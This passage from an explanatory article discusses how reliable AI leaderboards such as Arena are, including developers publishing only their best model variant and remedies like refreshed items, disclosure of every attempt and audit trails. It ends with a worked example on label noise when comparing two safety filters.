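Without shared tests, each company could choose questions that suited its own model, and customers could not compare the results. Leaderboards let small developers show that their models compete with those of large companies. They also let outsiders find mistakes. Bakshi, Moondra and their colleagues could examine Arena because it releases some of its votes, and it has also published the code that calculates its rankings.

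There is also good evidence that the ratings predict new votes. Bakshi and colleagues used two models' results against shared opponents to predict how the two would do against each other, then tested the prediction on entirely separate votes. For unrelated models, the observed odds rose almost exactly in step with the predicted odds, with a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. A model's success on Arena is therefore mostly not due to which opponents it happened to face. But all these votes came from Arena's visitors, so the result doesn't show that patients or pharmacists would rank the models the same way.

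A leaderboard can be useful even if the order of most neighbouring models is uncertain. The makers of the health assistant could use one to rule out models that are far behind, then test the top five or six on their own questions. Errors in the order of those leading models would matter little, because the makers would test them all.

### Which remedies work

**Private and refreshed items** make it harder for models to memorise the answers. LiveCodeBench, for example, dates its coding problems, so evaluators can limit a test to problems that appeared after the model was trained. New items may be harder or easier than old ones, so all the models in a comparison need to answer the same set. Private items are harder for outsiders to check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing its contents or how it was vetted.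 Even with private items, a developer can submit many variants of a model and publish only the best result.

**Disclosing every attempt** deals with that problem more directly. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish all scores permanently and limit each provider to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Yang and Chen suggest that each developer give the leaderboard the number of candidates and a record of how it fixed that set before seeing any benchmark results. The leaderboard could then publish how many hidden attempts a lead would withstand under stated assumptions. They acknowledge that a declared number doesn't prove the developer followed the rules, and a company could still run other tests elsewhere.

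Arena could avoid much of the bias by choosing models with one set of votes and scoring them with another. It showed that it can do this in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Counting only votes cast after each model's release would remove the part of its pre-release score that was due to luck, even if the provider never revealed how many variants it had tried. Arena would have to wait for new votes, and confidence intervals would be wider in the meantime.

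**Audit trails** help readers judge whether a benchmark's items are sound. Ganhotra wants them for companies' internal benchmarks as well as public ones. He criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task when it retired SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Without those verdicts, others cannot check OpenAI's findings or rescore their own models on the sound tasks. Publishing them could help developers train on the test, but that matters less for a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommends.

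An evaluator who has kept each model's answers can test a lead against label noise with almost no extra work. Suppose two filters each label 500 of the health assistant's replies "safe" or "unsafe". Filter A matches 400 of the gold labels (80%) and filter B matches 390 (78%). They give the same answer for 450 replies. Of the other 50, A matches the gold label on 30 and B on 20. Mistakes in the gold labels for the 450 replies affect both filters equally, so only mistakes in the other 50 could change which filter leads.

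The lead of 2 points has a 95% interval of about 2.8 points either way, so it could be due to chance. If just six of the 30 labels that favour A were wrong, B would also move ahead, 26 to 24. A pharmacist can reread all 50 replies in an afternoon without knowing which filter gave which answer. If the pharmacist finds either label defensible for 15 of them, the makers should report that the filters are too close to rank.
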